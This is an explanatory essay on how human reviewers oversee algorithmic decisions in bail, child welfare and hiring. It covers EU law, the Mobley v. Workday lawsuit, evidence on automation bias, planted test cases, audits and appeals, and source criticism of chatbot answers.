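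Some newer studies favour human judgement over algorithms acting alone. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that a risk score's recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to a human. The score was a simple points system, so a machine-learning model might have done better. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports about children to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and White children, and the workers reduced it to 9%. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the algorithm's limitations.

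The objection therefore shows that a second look by a human isn't always an improvement. It doesn't rule out review by people who know something relevant that the model doesn't, and Angelova and colleagues' study shows that an organisation with enough cases can identify those people. Such an organisation can therefore audit human judgement, though at much greater expense than a model's.

The bail model also predicted only whether a person would miss court. In two other studies in New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) reduced missed court dates by 13% to 21% with a clearer summons form and text-message reminders. Those studies covered low-level offences, so reminders may work less well for people whom a judge might jail. But someone first had to see missed dates as a result of forgetting rather than a trait of the defendant, and ranking defendants by risk more accurately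 would not have led to that idea.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

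Baldini's *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* notes that Article 22 of the GDPR offers little detail on how to carry out human intervention. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could seemingly avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities reject this reading, and their guidance says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

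Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include most software for screening job applicants. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. They must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, is the only psychological bias the Act names. The same paper criticises the Act for placing this duty on providers alone, because the causes of automation bias include the reviewer's motivation and the organisation they work for. An employer's main duty is to assign reviewers with the right competence.

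Making people aware of discrimination seems a weak remedy, because the Joint Research Centre's warning about it had little effect on what professionals thought of the unfair system. While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop can't correct an AI in every case, but the final text omits this warning.

These AI Act duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, confirms that the start date for recruitment software and other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore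 buy a screening tool in 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in the United States is testing who is liable when a person and a program both take part in rejecting a job applicant. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleged that companies using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

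Workday sells software and doesn't employ the people it screens, so the first dispute was whether anyone could sue it for discrimination in hiring. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Law and the Workplace, Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday's tools their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. In May 2025 the court let people over 40 join a collective age claim, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this a "low bar". The June 2026 ruling also preserved a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. Two weeks later, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday appeal early on the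 age claims.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest filings, from 10 November. Workday wants to break up the age discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to stop other applicants from suing as a class. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000. And applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

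These are one side's arguments. Workday denies discriminating, no court has ruled on whether it did, and the hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. Workday's defence depends heavily on the human reviewer. If recruiters really considered each application, Workday has a good point. If they moved people on "almost blindly", like the recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed, the ranking effectively determined who advanced. To tell which happened, a court would need records of what recruiters saw and how often they went against the software. By Workday's account, the data from the case doesn't even include age, which is why the applicants' expert did not analyse it.

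### Oversight that legitimises a faulty system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. It finds that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. An agency can still buy a tool it would never trust to run alone, assign a person to oversee it, and point to that person when someone objects. The policy gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for the agency and the vendor to avoid responsibility.

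Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a draft, made a similar proposal for Europe. Approval of a high-risk system would require randomised trials of whether people can use its good advice and reject its bad advice. A system with biases that reviewers couldn't prevent would be banned in that form. The article's author and colleagues had earlier run an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

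Article 14 doesn't require such a trial. A trial would cost money, and reviewers who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual. But a bad result would still be informative, because reviewers who miss a bias while being watched are unlikely to catch it otherwise. The Washington experiment, with 528 participants and a simulated AI, shows that a trial doesn't have to be enormous.

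### Judging first and seeing both sides

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer has their own opinion to compare with it. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who got the advice with an explanation straight away. They also liked these versions least, so an employer who asked staff which version they preferred might pick one that leads them to accept more wrong suggestions.

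That is good evidence that judging first makes people less likely to copy the AI's prejudices, but they can still be biased by their own. In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen had people make predictions about defendants and borrowers with an algorithm's help, and in one version participants made their own prediction first. In every version, participants showed bias in how they responded to the algorithm and couldn't tell how accurate it was.

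Reviewers can also ask the AI for the evidence on each side instead of a verdict. In a study of house-price classification, Thao Le and colleagues (2024) found that people who got evidence for and against each possible answer made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation, though they also rejected slightly more good advice. In a fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, people were less likely to believe a language model's mistakes when it gave arguments both for and against a claim, but they did no better than people using a search engine. Neither experiment measured bias against a group. An AI that has learned a prejudice may also list it as a point against an applicant, although the reviewer then at least has a chance to notice it.

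### Time, authority and planted mistakes

Charvi Rastogi and colleagues showed in a 2022 experiment that more time helps people move away from a wrong AI suggestion. The best evidence on the authority to overrule AI comes from the Allegheny County child welfare hotline, where a technical fault made some risk scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the family. Permission to overrule a score probably achieves little without such information.

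Airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and see who misses them. An employer could likewise plant applications with deliberately wrong scores. This is useful when real mistakes are rare, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

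Planted mistakes seem to have a more reliable effect on how people check than on what they decide. In a small 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, participants who had experienced failures of an automated aid in training verified its later advice more thoroughly, but some still followed it when it was wrong. Planted mistakes are more convincing as a test of reviewers than as training, if there are enough of them. Someone who misses half of all errors has a 25% chance of catching two out of two planted mistakes, but only about a 3% chance of catching five out of five.

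### Logs, audits and appeals

A log of overrides can show whether reviewers treat groups differently, as the Kentucky bail records did. Suppose an employer's AI rejects 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and reviewers overturn the rejections of 30 women and 60 men. The reviewers may prefer men, or the AI may have wrongly rejected more men than women. To find out, the employer can have other people assess a sample of the rejected applications without knowing the applicants' sex or the earlier decisions. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, employers that use high-risk AI may also process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards.

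A log has no effect until somebody acts on it, but there is some evidence that publicizing bias can reduce it. In May 2007, American newspapers reported a study that had found racial bias in the fouls called by professional basketball referees. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018) found that the bias continued until then and disappeared afterwards. Their study is unusual in showing a change in biased decisions themselves, but it wasn't an experiment, and referees, unlike recruiters, make their decisions in front of thousands of people.

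Audits of final outcomes can put similar pressure on companies. After a 2018 audit named three companies whose face-analysis software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2019) found that all three had cut their error rates for this group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Compulsory audits have had weaker results. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. One reason is that employers largely decide whether the law covers their tools. Published audits can also miss bias, and Sellers mentions Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an audit overall while systematically screening out some groups.

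Appeals let people affected by a decision supply information missing from the record. In a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people judged an imaginary loan decision. They considered the process fairer if the applicant could contest it, while human oversight made no clear difference. The experiment measured perceived fairness and did not test whether either safeguard makes decisions less biased.

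A right of appeal can also fail in practice. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's computer system accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. They could appeal, but many did not see the notices in time. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement, it found that 93% involved no fraud.

### One shortlist, step by step

Suppose 60 people apply for a job as a laboratory technician, and the employer can interview six. An AI scores every application from 0 to 100. The reviewer might work through them like this:

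| Step | What the reviewer sees | What she asks | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Work history and skills test, without names or AI scores | Can this person do the job? | Her mark from 1 to 5, with a reason |
| Compare both sides | The AI's score and its evidence for and against | Does each point matter for this job? | Any point she rejects |
| Decide | The full application wherever she and the AI disagree | What do I know that the AI didn't consider? | Her decision and whether she overruled the AI |
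| Planted cases | Invented applications with wrong scores, mixed in with the rest | The same questions as for the others | Whether she corrected the scores |
| Log by group | Overrides over the past year | Do I rescue some groups more often? | Her explanation, and a blind re-marking |
| Outcome audit | Interviews, job offers and later work, by group | Whom did we wrongly turn away? | Selection rates, and the results of rechecking some rejections |
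| Appeal | An applicant's objection, which goes to a different reviewer | What does the new information change? | The result, and who else it affects |

One applicant scores 41, which ranks him 34th. The reviewer had already given him 4 out of 5 because his skills test was among the best. The AI's points against him are a two-year gap in employment and an "unprofessional" covering letter. When she rings him about the gap, he says he was nursing his father. The letter is in African American English, and the job is running blood tests. She rejects both points and invites him to an interview.

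Because she wrote down her reasons, the employer can search for everyone else who lost points for a gap or for tone, including people no reviewer helped. If she had only moved him up the list, the AI would have treated the next applicant like him the same way.

She found him only because she read all 60 applications. At three minutes each, this took three hours, and 600 would have taken 30 hours. With that many, she could read every application near the cut-off and a random 60 of those below it. This would miss some good applicants but would show how often the AI rejects them. Many employers don't look below the cut-off at all. Sellers cites a survey in which half the employers using AI in hiring said their tools automatically reject up to 50% of applications before any human review.

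No experiment cited here has tested the whole sequence. The early steps have the best evidence for making people copy the AI less, but only the log and the audit could reveal whether decisions are still biased. An employer that could afford only some of the steps might do best to have reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's judgement, and to audit the outcomes.

### Source criticism for chatbot answers

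A person alone with a chatbot has no override log or outcome audit. Historians assess individual claims through source criticism, which starts by asking who made a document, when, for whom, and what is missing.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that few women became engineers in the 1950s because most preferred other work. A company built the chatbot, but other people wrote the texts behind the claim. To find out who they were, the user asks for a source and opens it. It is a recruitment report that an engineering firm wrote in 1956. The date matters because the chatbot has restated an old opinion in modern English. The firm wrote the report for its directors, who may have wanted to hear that their hiring was fair. The report leaves out the women the firm turned down and the rules at some companies that made women resign when they married. It is therefore poor evidence of what women wanted,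 though it is still good evidence of what the firm told its directors.

The hardest question is what is missing, because a fluent answer has no visible gaps. Waddington got four chatbots to mention the missing Indigenous forestry practices only because she already knew about them. Someone without that knowledge can ask whom the answer describes, then look for something those people wrote themselves. Asking the chatbot what it left out may produce useful leads, but its explanation for the omission is not evidence, as Waddington's question about the German soldier showed.

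Historians don't always evaluate online sources well. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, and official-looking logos and web addresses misled many of them. The fact-checkers quickly left the site and looked it up in other sources, and they reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. Wineburg and colleagues later tested lessons in this habit, which they call lateral reading, in a study of 499 American secondary school students. Students who took the six lessons improved significantly more than those who had ordinary classes.

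Those lessons were about websites, which usually have an owner readers can look up. A chatbot's answer may combine many texts without citing any. If it gives no source and the user can't find one, the user can still treat the answer as a suggestion of what to look for.
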